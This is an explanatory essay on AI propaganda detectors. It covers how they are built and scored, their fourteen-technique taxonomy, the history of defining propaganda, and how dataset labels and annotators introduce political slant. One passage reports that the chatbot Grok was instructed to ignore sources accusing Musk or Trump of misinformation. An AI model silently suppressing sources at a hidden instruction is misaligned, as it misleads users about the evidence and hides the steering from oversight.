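# When an AI system decides what counts as propaganda in the news: the risks of politicisation

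## What does an AI propaganda detector do, and what would politicise it?

A propaganda detector is software that marks the passages in a news article it classifies as propagandistic, or scores how propagandistic the whole article is. Research groups in Qatar, Zurich, New York and elsewhere have built these tools since about 2019, mostly as reading aids. Some builders also recommend them for moderating social media.

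*SemEval-2020 Task 11* (Da San Martino, Barrón-Cedeño and colleagues, 2020) reports on a research competition for propaganda detectors. Its example of loaded language, meaning words with strong emotional force, is a headline from the first spring of the coronavirus pandemic: "Outrage as Donald Trump suggests injecting disinfectant to kill virus."

*Propasafe-Hybrid* (Kimmeth, Roy and Sharma, 2026) describes a tool of the same name that a reader could use to check the article. The tool strips the adverts and menus from the web page and splits the text into sentences. A classifier (a program that has learned from labelled examples to sort texts into categories) then gives each sentence a probability of being propaganda. The tool marks sentences yellow between 0.50 and 0.75 and red above 0.75, and leaves those below 0.50 unmarked. If our headline gets 0.8, the tool marks it red and sends it,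 with a list of definitions of propaganda techniques, to a language model, an AI system that is trained on large amounts of text and can read and write on instruction. The model returns the name of a technique, presumably "loaded language" here, and a short explanation. In an article of 40 sentences, five to eight typically reach the language model. A summary screen shows the percentage of sentences flagged.

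The summary screen calls yellow sentences "mild" and red ones "severe", but the colours are based on the classifier's confidence that a sentence is propaganda, so a trivial piece of propaganda can be labelled "severe". The language model can't change the classifier's verdict. If it finds no technique in a red sentence, the sentence stays red and the explanation panel stays blank. Afroz, Vardhan and Akhtar (2026), in *Reasoning for Propaganda Detection via Label-Guided CoT Optimisation*, argue against explanations produced after the verdict. They think an explanation deserves trust only if the reasoning produced the decision, and their own detector writes its reasoning first and derives the marked passages from it.

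### Two ways of building one

The older method is to train a classifier. People read articles and mark the propagandistic passages, and a learning program adjusts its weights until its marks resemble theirs. For the 2020 competition, six professional annotators marked 8,981 passages in 536 news articles. The organisers split the task into two steps, finding the passage and then naming the propaganda technique, and many later detectors do the same.

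The newer method uses a page of instructions instead of a collection of labelled articles. In *Large Language Models for Propaganda Detection*, Sprenkamp, Jones and Zavolokina (2023) gave GPT-4 a definition and one example of each propaganda technique, about 740 tokens (word fragments) in all, followed by the article, and asked which techniques it contained. They needed labelled articles to test this detector but not to build it. Whoever controls the instructions can change the detector in a minute by editing a definition.

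Propaganda detection tools have changed as the methods have. Proppy (Barrón-Cedeño, Da San Martino and colleagues, *Proppy*, 2019) learned from articles by known propaganda sources and gave each article a single "propaganda index" between 0 and 1. A year later, an overlapping team released Prta (Da San Martino, Shaar and colleagues, *Prta*, 2020), which marked individual passages and named the technique in each. From 2023, developers used language models for much of the work, in prototypes such as the Zurich group's ClarifAI and in browser extensions that explain their flags. Propasafe-Hybrid, from October 2026, combines the two methods, using a trained classifier to decide what counts as propaganda and a language model to explain the decision.

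### Counting the mistakes

Suppose annotators marked 10 sentences in a long article, and a detector flags 16, of which 8 are among the annotators' 10. Precision is the share of flags that match the annotators' marks: 8 out of 16, or 50%. Recall is the share of the annotators' sentences that the detector caught: 8 out of 10, or 80%. The other 8 flags are false positives, passages flagged as propaganda that, by the standard in use, are not. F1 rolls precision and recall into one number, their harmonic mean:

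F1 = 2 × (50 × 80) / (50 + 80) ≈ 62

The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of the two figures, so a detector can't earn a good F1 by flagging everything.

These invented numbers are close to real ones. Creanga, Lihor and Dinu (2026), in *Unmasking Propaganda*, asked a range of models which of the competition's techniques each article contained. The best instructed language model, Gemini Flash 2.5, had a precision of 54%, a recall of 78% and an F1 of 63.6. The best trained classifier did about as well on this test, with an F1 of 63.2. A version of GPT-3.5 with extra training on the same data had a precision of 72% and a recall of 45%, so it made fewer wrong accusations than Gemini but missed more than half of the techniques.

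The wording of the instructions can greatly shift the balance between recall and precision. When Creanga and colleagues asked GPT-4.1 to explain each technique it listed, its recall rose from 71% to 95%, but its precision fell from 54% to 37%, so nearly two flags in three were wrong. Sprenkamp and colleagues had earlier tried much the same change on GPT-4, and precision rose four points while recall fell seven. Asking for explanations apparently doesn't always make a detector more precise, so each combination of model and instructions has to be tested.

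Scores also drop as the question gets more exact. *ProBel* (Kmainasi, Shahroor and colleagues, 2026) splits detection into four questions: whether there is propaganda, which technique it uses, where it appears, and why. On the yes-or-no question for English sentences, GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, both since superseded, scored about 66 and 67 without special training. Random guessing scores 47 on that scale, and a much smaller model trained for the task scored 73.5. When the systems had to mark the right passage with the right technique, GPT-5 fell to about 20 and the trained model to 24. Part of that drop comes from disagreements over where a passage begins and ends. Still, the software's output matches the annotators' judgements least in the coloured highlights, which look like the most precise thing a detector offers.

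These scores only measure agreement with the annotators, so a detector that perfectly reproduced its annotators' politics would score 100. F1 also doesn't show which outlets the false positives affect. Two detectors could have the same score even if one spread its mistakes evenly and the other concentrated them on one side's newspapers.

### The fourteen techniques

The competition's list of 14 techniques has become a standard reference. It is based on the 18 techniques in *Fine-Grained Analysis of Propaganda in News Articles* (2019); the organisers merged some rare ones and dropped one. Other lists vary in length; one from 1939 has seven techniques, and Wikipedia's had 67. Later researchers sort techniques into six groups, and the 14 fit into them roughly as follows.

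| Group | Techniques on the 2020 list | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Manipulative wording | Loaded language; repetition; exaggeration or minimisation | "Outrage as Donald Trump suggests…" |
| Attack on reputation | Name calling or labelling; doubt | "Can the same be said for the Obama Administration?" (doubt) |
| Justification | Appeal to fear or prejudice; flag-waving; appeal to authority; bandwagon or reductio ad Hitlerum | "Mueller attempts to stop the will of We the People!!!" (flag-waving) |
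| Simplification | Causal oversimplification; black-and-white fallacy | Blaming the Second World War on France's declaration of war alone |
| Call | Slogans; thought-terminating cliché | "BUILD THE WALL!" |
| Distraction | Whataboutism, straw man or red herring | Answering Trump's talk of war by noting that he avoided military service (whataboutism) |

Bandwagon is the technique of urging people to do something because everyone else does. Reductio ad Hitlerum discredits an idea by pointing out that a hated group likes it, so it arguably belongs with the attacks on reputation. A thought-terminating cliché is a stock phrase that shuts down discussion. Whataboutism answers an argument by accusing the opponent of hypocrisy, a straw man replaces the opponent's position with a weaker one, and a red herring changes the subject.

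Some of these techniques are common in everyday journalism. Doubt, for example, is defined as "questioning the credibility of someone or something", which covers much of investigative reporting. The list also leaves out card stacking, the selective presentation of facts. Da San Martino and colleagues kept only techniques that a reader can judge from the text alone, and spotting card stacking means comparing several sources. A detector built on this list would therefore not flag a calmly worded article that omits half the story.

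The detectors don't use the whole list evenly either. Loaded language is about twice as common in the competition's articles as the next technique, name calling. The better models that Creanga and colleagues tested reached an F1 of about 95 on loaded language, probably in part because most articles contain some, while none got above 21 on bandwagon. So a flag from one of these tools most often means that the wording is strong, and an outlet that favours emotive language will get more flags than a more restrained one, regardless of intent.

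None of this checks facts, and a true statement can still be propaganda. The usual definition of propaganda, though not the only one, is a deliberate attempt to influence opinion. Media bias, a lean in what an outlet covers or how it words things, need not be deliberate. Software can analyse wording but not intention, so it uses the techniques as a proxy for intention. When the makers of Prta ran it on a speech Winston Churchill gave in May 1940, it found heavy use of flag-waving and appeal to fear. They thought this understandable, since Churchill was preparing the country for war. They say propaganda can be true or false, harmful or harmless, and "it could even be good", but few newspapers would take the label that way.

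### From a highlight to a penalty

How much a wrong flag matters depends on how it is used. In the mildest use, the tool highlights a passage and leaves the reader to judge. Prta has a slider that lets the reader set how confident the software must be before it highlights a passage. *A Browser-based Open Source Assistant for Multimodal Content Verification* (2026) describes a tool that works the same way, covers 23 techniques and has an average F1 of just under 24 across nine languages. That is a poor score, but the reader can see the passage and ignore a wrong flag.

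A tool can also score the whole article. Prta divides the number of words in flagged passages by the number of words in the article, so 60 flagged words in an 800-word article give a score of 0.075. The score doesn't depend on which technique the software found, so a word in a slogan counts as much as a word in an appeal to ethnic prejudice.

A tool that adds up its results across many articles is rating the outlet. Prta charted the techniques each outlet used on a topic, and its makers compared the BBC with Fox News on gun control. Both used a lot of loaded language, but the BBC also relied on labelling and doubt, and Fox News on flag-waving and slogans. Hardly anyone can check such a rating, because that would mean rereading a few hundred articles. The rating may also be applied to every article the outlet publishes, including those with nothing to flag.

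The most serious use is cutting an outlet's reach, advertising or access, as when a platform shows it to fewer people, advertisers pull out, or a government blocks the site. In 2020, the researchers behind the competition saw detectors as a way to teach people to spot propaganda without help, not as a way to restrict outlets, and they warned that a system may detect propaganda falsely. Yet *Propaganda / Persuasion Techniques Detection*, a web page of Tanbih, the wider project they worked in, recommends detection for content moderation on social media, "helping to filter out propaganda". Kmainasi and colleagues, whose own system is among the newest, warn that such tools could suppress legitimate criticism, satire or political expression, and want trained human reviewers in charge where the stakes are high. When a platform filters on a detector's verdict, the software no longer advises readers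 but acts as an arbiter, and readers who never see the passage can't disagree with the flag.

### Three senses of politicisation

People who worry that a detector will become political can mean that it will have a built-in slant, that someone will deliberately control it, or that people will lose trust in it. Any of these can happen without the other two.

Built-in slant means that a detector's verdicts favour one side although nobody intended it. Germani and Spitale (2025), in *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, had four language models rate how far they agreed with 4,800 short statements on political, social and health topics. Without a named author, average agreement was above 90%. When the researchers attributed the same statements to "a person from China", all four models agreed less. DeepSeek's model, which is itself Chinese, showed the largest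 drop, about 6% overall and 24% on international politics. The models came from rival companies in the United States, France and China, so it is hard to believe that all of them planned this. Agreeing with a statement is a different task from labelling propaganda, but a detector that is given the byline may well show the same bias.

Deliberate control means that a government, owner or funder steers the detector's verdicts. In July 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, changed the internal instructions of its chatbot Grok so that it would assume that viewpoints from the media are biased (Quiroz-Gutierrez, *Users accuse Elon Musk’s Grok of a rightward tilt*, 2025). That February, users had found a line telling Grok to ignore all sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation (Fortune, 2025). A cofounder blamed an employee who had acted without approval, and the company removed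 the line. Grok is a general chatbot, but a single sentence could also bias a detector that runs on written instructions. Users found the February line because xAI lets people see Grok's instructions. If a detector's instructions were hidden, a funder could steer its verdicts for years without readers losing confidence in it.

Lost trust means that people see the detector as taking a side, whether or not it does. In the experiment behind *Visual Indicators to Increase the Detection of Linguistic Media Bias* (2026), participants on the left and on the right tended to overlook bias in statements that matched their politics, and found those statements more trustworthy whether they were biased or not. The sample leaned liberal, so the finding is less secure for conservatives. Afroz and colleagues expect that readers who agree with propaganda may likewise take it as neutral or factual. If so,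 even a detector that was always right, run by people with no agenda, would keep flagging sentences that many of its readers regard as fact. Each camp would probably remember the flags on its own side's articles and conclude that the detector favoured the other side.

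## Can propaganda be defined without taking a political side?

The makers of a detector could answer complaints from both camps if they had a definition of propaganda that neither thought partisan. Scholars and lawmakers have tried to write one since the 1930s. Most of their definitions use one or more of four tests: what the author intended, which techniques the text uses, whether it misleads people, and who is behind it.

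### Four tests for propaganda

Many of the best-known definitions use the intent test. The Institute for Propaganda Analysis (1938), an American group that taught people to recognise propaganda, defined it as any opinion or action deliberately designed to influence others towards a goal chosen in advance. Jowett and O'Donnell (2015), in *Propaganda & Persuasion*, call it a "deliberate, systematic attempt to shape perceptions, manipulate cognitions, and direct behavior" that serves the propagandist's purpose. They distinguish it from persuasion, which is meant to meet the needs of both sides.

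In an earlier edition of the textbook, Jowett and O'Donnell warn that finding this purpose takes "considerable investigation", and they want researchers to follow a campaign over time. Detectors that see only the text have to guess the purpose. Barrón-Cedeño and colleagues open their paper on Proppy with the Institute's definition, but the program estimates the probability of "propagandistic intent" from features such as vocabulary, punctuation and reading difficulty. For *PropaInsight*, Liu, Ai and colleagues (2024) asked annotators to sum up the intent behind news articles in one sentence each. GPT-4 Turbo's sentences scored 0.87 for similarity to theirs, where 1 is a perfect match. But the annotators inferred the intent from the same text as the model, so the score shows only that the model and the annotators made similar guesses.

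The technique test defines propaganda by its methods. The French thinker Jacques Ellul, in *Propaganda*, defines it as "a set of methods employed by an organized group" to draw a mass of people into its actions through psychological manipulation. He refuses to judge it by the cause it serves, and treats Soviet, Nazi and American propaganda as essentially the same. Software does best on this test because loaded words and slogans appear in the text. But Ellul meant campaigns that surround people for years, and he included public relations, advertising and even Hollywood films. He thought researchers who tested propaganda on small groups in small doses were no longer studying propaganda, and a detector that marks sentences in one article works on an even smaller scale.

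The philosopher Jason Stanley (2015) argues in *Propaganda Defined* that propaganda can be true. His example is a non-Muslim American politician who says, truthfully, "There are Muslims among us" in order to frighten people. Stanley thinks propaganda can also be sincere, since Hitler believed what he said about Jews. He describes the classical idea of propaganda as "manipulation of the rational will to close off debate", which a speaker can do with true statements if the audience already holds the relevant false beliefs. Asking whether a text misleads its readers is therefore a better test than asking whether it is false. Software can compare a claim with reference material, but it can't find an omitted fact by reading the article alone, and it can't predict what a true sentence will suggest to readers without knowing what they believe.

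The source test classifies a message by who wrote or paid for it. Ellul describes how some American writers reasoned that if a certain person is a propagandist, whatever that person says or does is propaganda. Labelling articles by their outlet depends on the same reasoning. A detector can use a byline if its input includes one, but an article rarely includes information about who funds the newspaper.

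### Three invented articles

The four tests can be tried on three made-up items. The first is a city health department's appeal: "Measles can kill. Don't let your child be next." Everything in it is true. The second is a sober report by a state news agency that a new dam will supply 400,000 homes. It doesn't mention that soldiers drove 2,000 villagers from the valley. The third is an editorial in a privately owned opposition paper: "These thieves sold our water. Throw them out on Sunday!" The government did sell the water company.

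| Test | Health appeal | State-media report | Opposition editorial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intent | Yes: it aims to change what parents do | Probably, but nothing in the text shows it | Yes: it asks for votes |
| Technique | Yes: appeal to fear | No, unless omission counts as a technique | Yes: name calling and a slogan |
| Misleading content | No | Yes | No, unless readers take "thieves" literally |
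| Source | Only if every government body counts | Yes | No |

No item gets the same result on all four tests. A detector that uses only the text would probably flag the health appeal and the editorial but pass the report on the dam, the only one of the three that hides anything. Calling the health appeal propaganda has precedent. Jowett and O'Donnell mention a 2013 British Library exhibition that counted disease warnings and road-safety lessons for children as propaganda.

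Each test is also harder on some kinds of politics than on others. The intent test more easily catches parties and charities that campaign openly than people who hide their aims. The technique test is hardest on angry writing, which probably comes more often from people out of power, since a ministry seldom needs to sound angry. The misleading-content test favours whoever keeps the records that fact-checkers rely on, which in the country with the dam may well be the government.

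The source test depends on which sponsors people distrust. *Glittering Generalities* (Bauer, 2024) describes an example from the 1930s. Edward Filene, a department-store owner who supported President Roosevelt's New Deal, thought that newspaper publishers and bankers were using propaganda to turn the public against it. In 1937 the conservative magazine *American Mercury* published a three-part exposé of propaganda by New Deal agencies, and accused Filene of spreading it.

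### The Institute for Propaganda Analysis

Filene also promised the money for the Institute for Propaganda Analysis, which opened in New York in October 1937. Clyde Miller, a journalist who taught at Columbia University's Teachers College, ran it. The Institute told its readers that they could suppress propaganda, answer it with more propaganda, or analyse it, and that the Institute had chosen analysis.

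Its second newsletter listed the seven devices that made it famous. Sproule (2001), in *Authorship and Origins of the Seven Propaganda Devices*, credits the list to Miller, who drew on his lectures. Name calling attaches an ugly label to a person or idea, and glittering generalities attach a fine one, such as "freedom" or "the American way". Transfer borrows the prestige of something people revere, like a church or a flag. A testimonial links an idea to a person or organisation that the audience likes. In "plain folks", a leader poses as an ordinary person. The other two are card stacking and bandwagon. An earlier version had six devices and called transfer "flag waving". Name calling, bandwagon and flag waving are on the 2020 competition's list of 14 techniques.

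Teachers quickly adopted the devices. More than 400 high schools, colleges and universities joined a trial programme, and within a few years an estimated one million schoolchildren were using the method. Pupils in the Bronx wrote a play called "Snow White and the Seven Propaganda Devices".

The Institute defined propaganda neutrally, but in its first newsletter it also sorted propaganda into good and bad. Good propaganda agreed with "American principles of democracy", which it said included the freedom to join organisations that promote better working conditions. Congress had legally protected collective bargaining only two years earlier, and Americans were still arguing about it. Charles Beard, a historian on the board, had objected to an early draft that used "good and bad". He wrote to Miller, "You are not God," but he also proposed democratic principles as the test.

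Bauer concludes from the Institute's letters that it was producing propaganda by its own definition. Filene had written to Miller that he wanted "real 'propaganda'" against pressure groups and would limit his contributions if the project turned out to be mainly "scientific". That is strong evidence of what Filene wanted, but he died a month before the first newsletter came out, and the remaining board members disagreed about what the Institute should publish. In 1939 Hadley Cantril, a psychologist and former president of the Institute, passed on complaints that it analysed only reactionary propaganda. Miller usually answered that such propaganda made up at least 90% of what Americans heard. A month later, the Institute published an analysis of Communist propaganda. Leonard Doob, a Yale psychologist on the board, had tried to stop it. He admitted that the Institute needed such an analysis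 for its reputation, but feared it would help the Dies Committee, a congressional committee that was hunting for Communists. By February 1941 the committee was investigating the Institute.

The choice of targets caused trouble even when nobody disputed the definition, and so did treating all sides alike. After war began in Europe, the Institute pointed out propaganda devices in British as well as German messages. The columnist Max Lerner accused the Institute of turning Americans into a "nation of amateur detectives" who saw hidden propaganda in every warning about the Nazis. Some teachers worried more broadly that pupils who learned to spot devices would become cynical about everything. Sproule thinks this kind of criticism became damaging only when liberals began to favour joining the war and no longer wanted the public to be so sceptical.

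The Institute closed after the United States entered the war. In its farewell issue, in 1942, it gave as its reason that opponents of the government could misuse dispassionate analysis in wartime. Miller disagreed, and wrote that "the simple fact" was that the Institute had run out of money because readers weren't renewing their subscriptions. The remaining subscribers received *Common Sense*, a magazine that had recently repeated the charge that the Institute was a "subtle propaganda agency".

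### Can a law make the word neutral?

The Foreign Agents Registration Act of 1938 requires people in the United States who work for foreign governments and organisations to register and disclose their activities. In 1942 Congress added the term "political propaganda" for the material these agents had to label and report. The term covered any communication, true or false, meant to influence Americans on subjects including their country's foreign policy.

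In January 1983 the Justice Department told the National Film Board of Canada that three of its films, one about nuclear war and two about acid rain, were political propaganda. Barry Keene, a California state senator who wanted to show them, sued to stop the department from using the term. A Gallup poll had found that 49.1% of people would be less inclined to vote for a candidate who had shown the public three foreign films that the department classified as political propaganda. The question did not separate the effect of the word from the effect of the films being foreign, but the government offered no evidence against the poll's finding. Keene also had a statement from Doob, by then retired from Yale, who said that calling something propaganda implies "hidden or deceitful ideas", and that "political advocacy" would not stigmatise people in the same way.

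Keene won in the lower court but lost by five votes to three in the U.S. Supreme Court, in *Meese v. Keene* (1987). The majority agreed that he could sue because the term could hurt his reputation, but held that it did not violate his freedom of speech. Justice Stevens wrote that "propaganda" has a popular, insulting meaning and a broad, neutral one, and that Congress had used the neutral one. He added that judges should read a law as Congress wrote it, "not as it might be read by a layman". The department had also applied the term to films from friendly countries, including one called *A Conversation with Golda Meir*. The words "political propaganda" didn't appear on the films' labels, and Keene was free to show the films and tell audiences why he agreed with them.

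Justice Blackmun, for the dissenters, replied that the majority had answered "the wrong question". Keene's complaint was about how the public understood the word, especially when the government used it, and a definition in a statute couldn't change that. Blackmun also quoted a 1983 letter in which the Justice Department itself supported "a more neutral term" such as political "advocacy" or "information".

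The dissenters had the better evidence on how people react to the word. The majority found nothing in the record to show that the term had kept foreign films from audiences, but it cited a related case in a footnote in which customers had turned down the film about nuclear war because of the classification. In the Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995, Congress replaced "political propaganda" with "informational materials" and kept the duty to label them, so disclosure did not require the word. A developer who publishes a neutral definition for a propaganda detector has the same problem Congress had in 1942, because most readers will see the flag and not the definition.

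### The sceptic's argument

A sceptic can argue that no propaganda detector is neutral, in three steps:

1. "Propaganda" is an evaluative word. To call a political text propaganda is to criticise it.
2. People need political values to decide which political texts deserve that criticism.
3. Anyone who builds a propaganda detector has to build such values into it.

Therefore, no propaganda detector is politically neutral.

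Keene's case supports the first premise, and so does the history of the word "propaganda". The word entered politics through a Vatican body founded in 1622 to spread the Catholic faith, and Jowett and O'Donnell think it lost its neutrality because that body also opposed Protestantism. During the Second World War, when the director John Ford was making a film about the battle of Midway for the US Navy, his editor asked if it would be propaganda. Ford told him never to use that word in his presence again. Ellul shows that a scholar can use the word without praise or blame, but his definition is so broad that a detector based on it would have to flag most advertising and much entertainment. Such a detector would be of little use to newspaper readers, even though it would be even-handed.

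Stanley accepts something close to the second premise. He expects that charges of propaganda will "invariably be political", and defends that result. In the next chapter of his book, *Propaganda in Liberal Democracy*, he uses democratic ideals to help identify propaganda, much as Beard did in 1937. A critical review, *Propaganda about Propaganda*, agrees with him that propaganda can be true, but complains that he applies his theory in a "highly ideological way". If the review is right, even a careful philosopher couldn't keep his politics out of his judgements about propaganda. Doob's 1948 definition covered attempts to control people for ends "of doubtful value in a society at a particular time", so what counts as propaganda depends on what that society values at the time. By 1989 he thought that a clear definition was "neither possible nor desirable".

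But the second premise is too strong as it stands. Calling a letter a forgery is also a criticism, yet political opponents can agree that it is one because they share the relevant values. The sceptic needs to show that "propaganda" depends on values that opponents don't share. That is plausible for the word as a whole, but perhaps not for each propaganda technique. According to the Institute's 1939 book on its seven devices, excerpted in *The Iconography of Propaganda Analysis*, both good and bad propagandists use them. If so, a detector could point out a device and leave readers to judge the cause it serves.

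Appeal to fear is a good test of this reply. Suppose we define it as any attempt to win support for something by making people afraid of the alternative. "Vaccinate your child, or measles could kill her" fits the definition, and so does "Refuse the vaccine, or it could kill your child." An annotator can mark both without having a view on vaccines, so the reply works up to this point.

The definition also covers every honest warning, including a weather service's advice to leave before a hurricane. Most people would want to exclude those, and the obvious way is to count only fear that goes beyond the evidence. Stanley writes that emotions are often rational, and that propaganda in the classical sense stirs up emotions "that far surpass the evidence for their intensity". The Institute made a similar exception in a 1938 footnote, where it approved of giving millions of people an "emotional drive"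 to act on the facts about smallpox, typhoid and cancer. Medical evidence can settle how much fear of measles is reasonable, but how much fear of nuclear war was reasonable in 1983, or of immigration is reasonable today, is a large part of what the parties disagree about. A developer who excludes justified fear has to take a position on that, while one who doesn't will flag every warning, which is hardest on movements whose main message is that something terrible is coming.

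"There are Muslims among us" causes the opposite problem, because it contains no threat or frightening word. An annotator can only mark it as an appeal to fear by judging that the speaker is playing on the audience's prejudice. Few people would object to that judgement here. But a politician who says "crime is rising in our cities" might be playing on prejudice or just reporting the figures, and annotators' politics could easily affect which they decide it is.

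A narrow label such as "this passage warns of harm" avoids most of these difficulties, and it would apply to both sides of the vaccine argument. But it adds little that readers couldn't see for themselves. If the developer changes the label to "propaganda", it becomes an accusation, and somebody has to decide which warnings deserve it.

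## How do designers' choices decide what gets flagged?

The people who build a detector decide what gets flagged, mostly before anyone runs it on the news. They choose the propaganda techniques it looks for, the articles it learns from and the people who label those articles. If they use a language model, they also write its instructions. Then they set the score at which a flag appears, and they often rely on somebody's list of outlets to trust or distrust. A political slant can enter at any of these points, even if nobody on the team wants one.

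### The list of techniques

Developers sometimes use only part of a published list. In *When Agents Persuade*, Jose, Roongta and Greenstadt (2026) trained a technique detector to study propaganda written by language models. They kept six of the 18 techniques on the 2019 list: name calling, loaded language, doubt, appeal to fear, flag-waving, and exaggeration or minimisation. These six account for 75% of the marked passages in their data, while some of the others had only about 15 examples, very few for a detector to learn from.

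Limiting a detector to six techniques is sensible engineering, but it changes who gets flagged. One of the omitted techniques is whataboutism. The 2019 list illustrates it with Russia Today, the Russian state broadcaster, which used protests in Baltimore and Ferguson to argue that the United States had no right to lecture Russia on human rights. The six-technique detector has no label for that argument, but it does have one for insults, such as a columnist calling a minister a clown.

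The examples given with the definitions may also affect what annotators flag. The list comes from the Propaganda Techniques Corpus, a 2019 collection of news articles that the organisers of the 2020 competition later enlarged. It illustrates slogans with "Make America great again!" and name calling with "Republican congressweasels" and "Bush the Lesser". One Republican slogan and two insults to Republicans don't clearly favour a side, but an annotator who has just seen Trump's slogan as the example may be slower to mark Obama's "Yes we can".

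### Articles that inherit a label

Marking passages by hand is slow, so Proppy labelled publishers instead. It used the ratings of Media Bias/Fact Check, a website that judges news outlets for bias and accuracy, and gave every article the label of the outlet that published it. Researchers call this distant supervision. The resulting dataset, QProp, has 51,294 articles, of which 5,737 come from ten outlets that the website listed as propaganda and 45,557 from 94 others.

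Barrón-Cedeño and colleagues name the ten outlets without describing their politics, but all ten have a reputation as right-wing or libertarian American sites. They include LewRockwell.com and the anti-immigration site VDARE. Two of the ten, Freedom Outpost and FrontPage Magazine, supplied half of the propaganda articles. The 94 other outlets range from left to right on the website's own scale. A classifier trained on QProp therefore gets non-propaganda articles from both left and right, but no left-wing propaganda.

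The skew came from the choice of outlets and doesn't mean the researchers think only the right produces propaganda. *A Survey on Computational Propaganda Detection* (2020), by an overlapping team, calls Greta Thunberg's 2019 speech at the UN "highly propagandistic" in a footnote.

The effect of the skew is hard to judge. The right-wing outlets in the clean class should make a classifier less likely to treat conservative views as a sign of propaganda. Barrón-Cedeño and colleagues also cite earlier research that found the far left and the far right write in a very similar style, so a classifier that relies on style might detect left-wing propaganda without having trained on any. But nobody can test this on QProp, because it contains no left-wing propaganda.

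Many of the inherited labels are also wrong. A propaganda site may publish sober reports to gain credibility, and a respected newspaper may run a propagandistic article. Jose and colleagues randomly sampled 250 QProp articles labelled as propaganda and 250 labelled as clean. Two people read each article without knowing its label. Both agreed that 135 articles were propaganda and 346 were clean. Only 250 articles had been labelled as clean, so at least 96 of the 250 propaganda labels, or 38%, were wrong by the annotators' standard.

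*HQP* (Maarouf, Bär and colleagues, 2024) makes the same criticism of earlier datasets in general, and instead uses 30,000 items labelled by people. *SWARM* (2026) also uses human labels, for 2,183 web pages that search engines returned on topics of Russian propaganda. Its annotators found that about 20% of the pages from news outlets supported a propaganda narrative, and about the same share of pages from government sites. Labelling either whole category as propaganda would therefore have been wrong most of the time.

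### What a classifier learns from outlet labels

A classifier can use any feature that distinguishes articles labelled as propaganda from the rest. That feature could be manipulative language, but it could also be a topic an outlet covers often, the outlet's punctuation or a line at the bottom of every page.

Proppy's developers suspected this and tested for it. They first tested their classifiers on new articles from outlets in the training data. Then they split QProp again, training the classifiers on five of the propaganda outlets and testing whether they recognised articles from the other five.

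| What the classifier used | F1 on familiar outlets | F1 on new outlets |
|---|---|---|
| Words and short phrases | 75.6 | 44.8 |
| Sequences of three characters | 82.1 | 64.5 |
| 130 measures, such as sentiment and complexity | 51.0 | 47.0 |

The two columns aren't strictly comparable, since the second test left fewer propaganda outlets to learn from. But the classifier that used words lost about 31 points, and when it was trained on only one propaganda outlet, its average F1 on new outlets was below 3. It had evidently learned the topics and names that its training outlets wrote about. The character sequences capture style, which Barrón-Cedeño and colleagues conclude is the better guide to propaganda. Style is probably politically safer too, though an outlet's style can also reflect its genre or readership.

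The demonstration of Proppy used three articles about Donald Trump's meeting with Vladimir Putin in July 2018. Articles from Sky News and HuffPost got propaganda scores of about 0.3, and an opinion column on the Fox News site got 0.95. Three articles are too few to show that Proppy is slanted, and the column may have deserved its score. But the Sky News article wasn't mildly worded either, judging by the accusation of "semantic gymnastics" against Trump in its web address. A fair test would include a column against Trump as heated as the Fox News one.

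A French project had the same problem with different outlets. For *Exposing propaganda*, Faye, Icard and colleagues (2024) collected 18,729 articles in nine languages from five websites launched after Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, and Viginum, a French state agency that monitors foreign interference, had identified the sites as propaganda. The researchers named the dataset PPN, for "propagandist pseudo-news", and compared its English and French articles with 2,371 articles on the war from established newspapers.

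Faye and colleagues' best classifiers were right 99.7% of the time, and even a simple method based on word frequencies reached 96% in French and 98.5% in English. In the French texts, the propaganda used "Kiev" and mentioned Zelensky more often, while the newspapers used "Kyiv" and mentioned Putin more often. The newspapers also had more commas and weekday names, and used the word "lire" ("read") more often, perhaps because of links to other articles. These cues identify the five websites very well, but a newspaper that kept the older spelling of Kyiv out of habit would also look slightly more like propaganda. Faye and colleagues say that the dataset may be biased and that there is no guarantee the classifiers would work on other topics.

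The classifiers may partly have learned to recognise opinion writing. According to *Propaganda Forensics* (2026), 78% of the PPN articles are opinion and 3% are reporting, compared with 55% and 38% of the newspaper articles. A classifier trained on that mix could easily become more likely to flag editorials. Other differences, such as sourcing, are more relevant. In a sample of 100 articles, annotators found adequate sources in 35% of the propaganda articles and 80% of the others, and most people would accept poor sourcing as a fair reason for suspicion. *Reliable News or Propagandist News?* (2026) tries to make classification more robust by using genre, topic and persuasion techniques explicitly.

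People could also tell the PPN articles from the newspaper articles. Six annotators read 95 French articles without seeing their web addresses, and none of them called any newspaper article fake news. But the six included the experiment's designers, so this is weaker evidence than a test on outsiders.

### People who mark passages

The Propaganda Techniques Corpus was an attempt to avoid outlet labels. *Fine-Grained Analysis of Propaganda in News Articles* argues that such labels can help train a detector but can't fairly test one. The researchers therefore paid professionals to mark individual passages in 451 articles. But they still chose the articles using outlet ratings. Thirteen outlets that Media Bias/Fact Check rated as propaganda supplied 82% of the articles, and those thirteen include all ten propaganda outlets in QProp.

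Four annotators worked in two pairs, each covering about half of the articles. The members of a pair first marked each article separately, then met with a third person, the consolidator, discussed every marked passage and settled on a final version. This took 395 hours of work and produced 7,485 marked passages.

The researchers measured agreement between annotators with a statistic called gamma, where 1 means identical marks and 0 is about what chance would produce. Before the discussions, the two pairs of annotators scored 0.30 and 0.34 for marking the same passages, and 0.24 and 0.28 when the technique also had to match. Gamma is a strict measure, but the researchers still considered these scores low. When annotators disagreed, it was usually because one had marked a passage that the other had not. They seldom assigned different techniques to the same passage.

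Discussion then determined which of these marks were kept. Annotators had marked 11,122 passages that their partner had not, and 53% of these passages made it into the final version. That suggests that most of the Corpus began as one person's judgement. The share kept was 70% for one annotator and 31% for another, so some people's views counted for much more than others'. Agreement (gamma) between the annotators' original marks and the final version was between 0.42 and 0.76. These figures are higher partly because the final version was made from those marks.

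The labels in the Corpus record what two annotators and a consolidator could agree on after discussion, though researchers often call such labels "ground truth" or "gold". Another pair might have settled on different passages, but each article went to only one pair, so the Corpus can't be used to measure how different the result would have been. A passage counted as a detector's false positive on this data may be one that an annotator marked and then gave up in the discussion.

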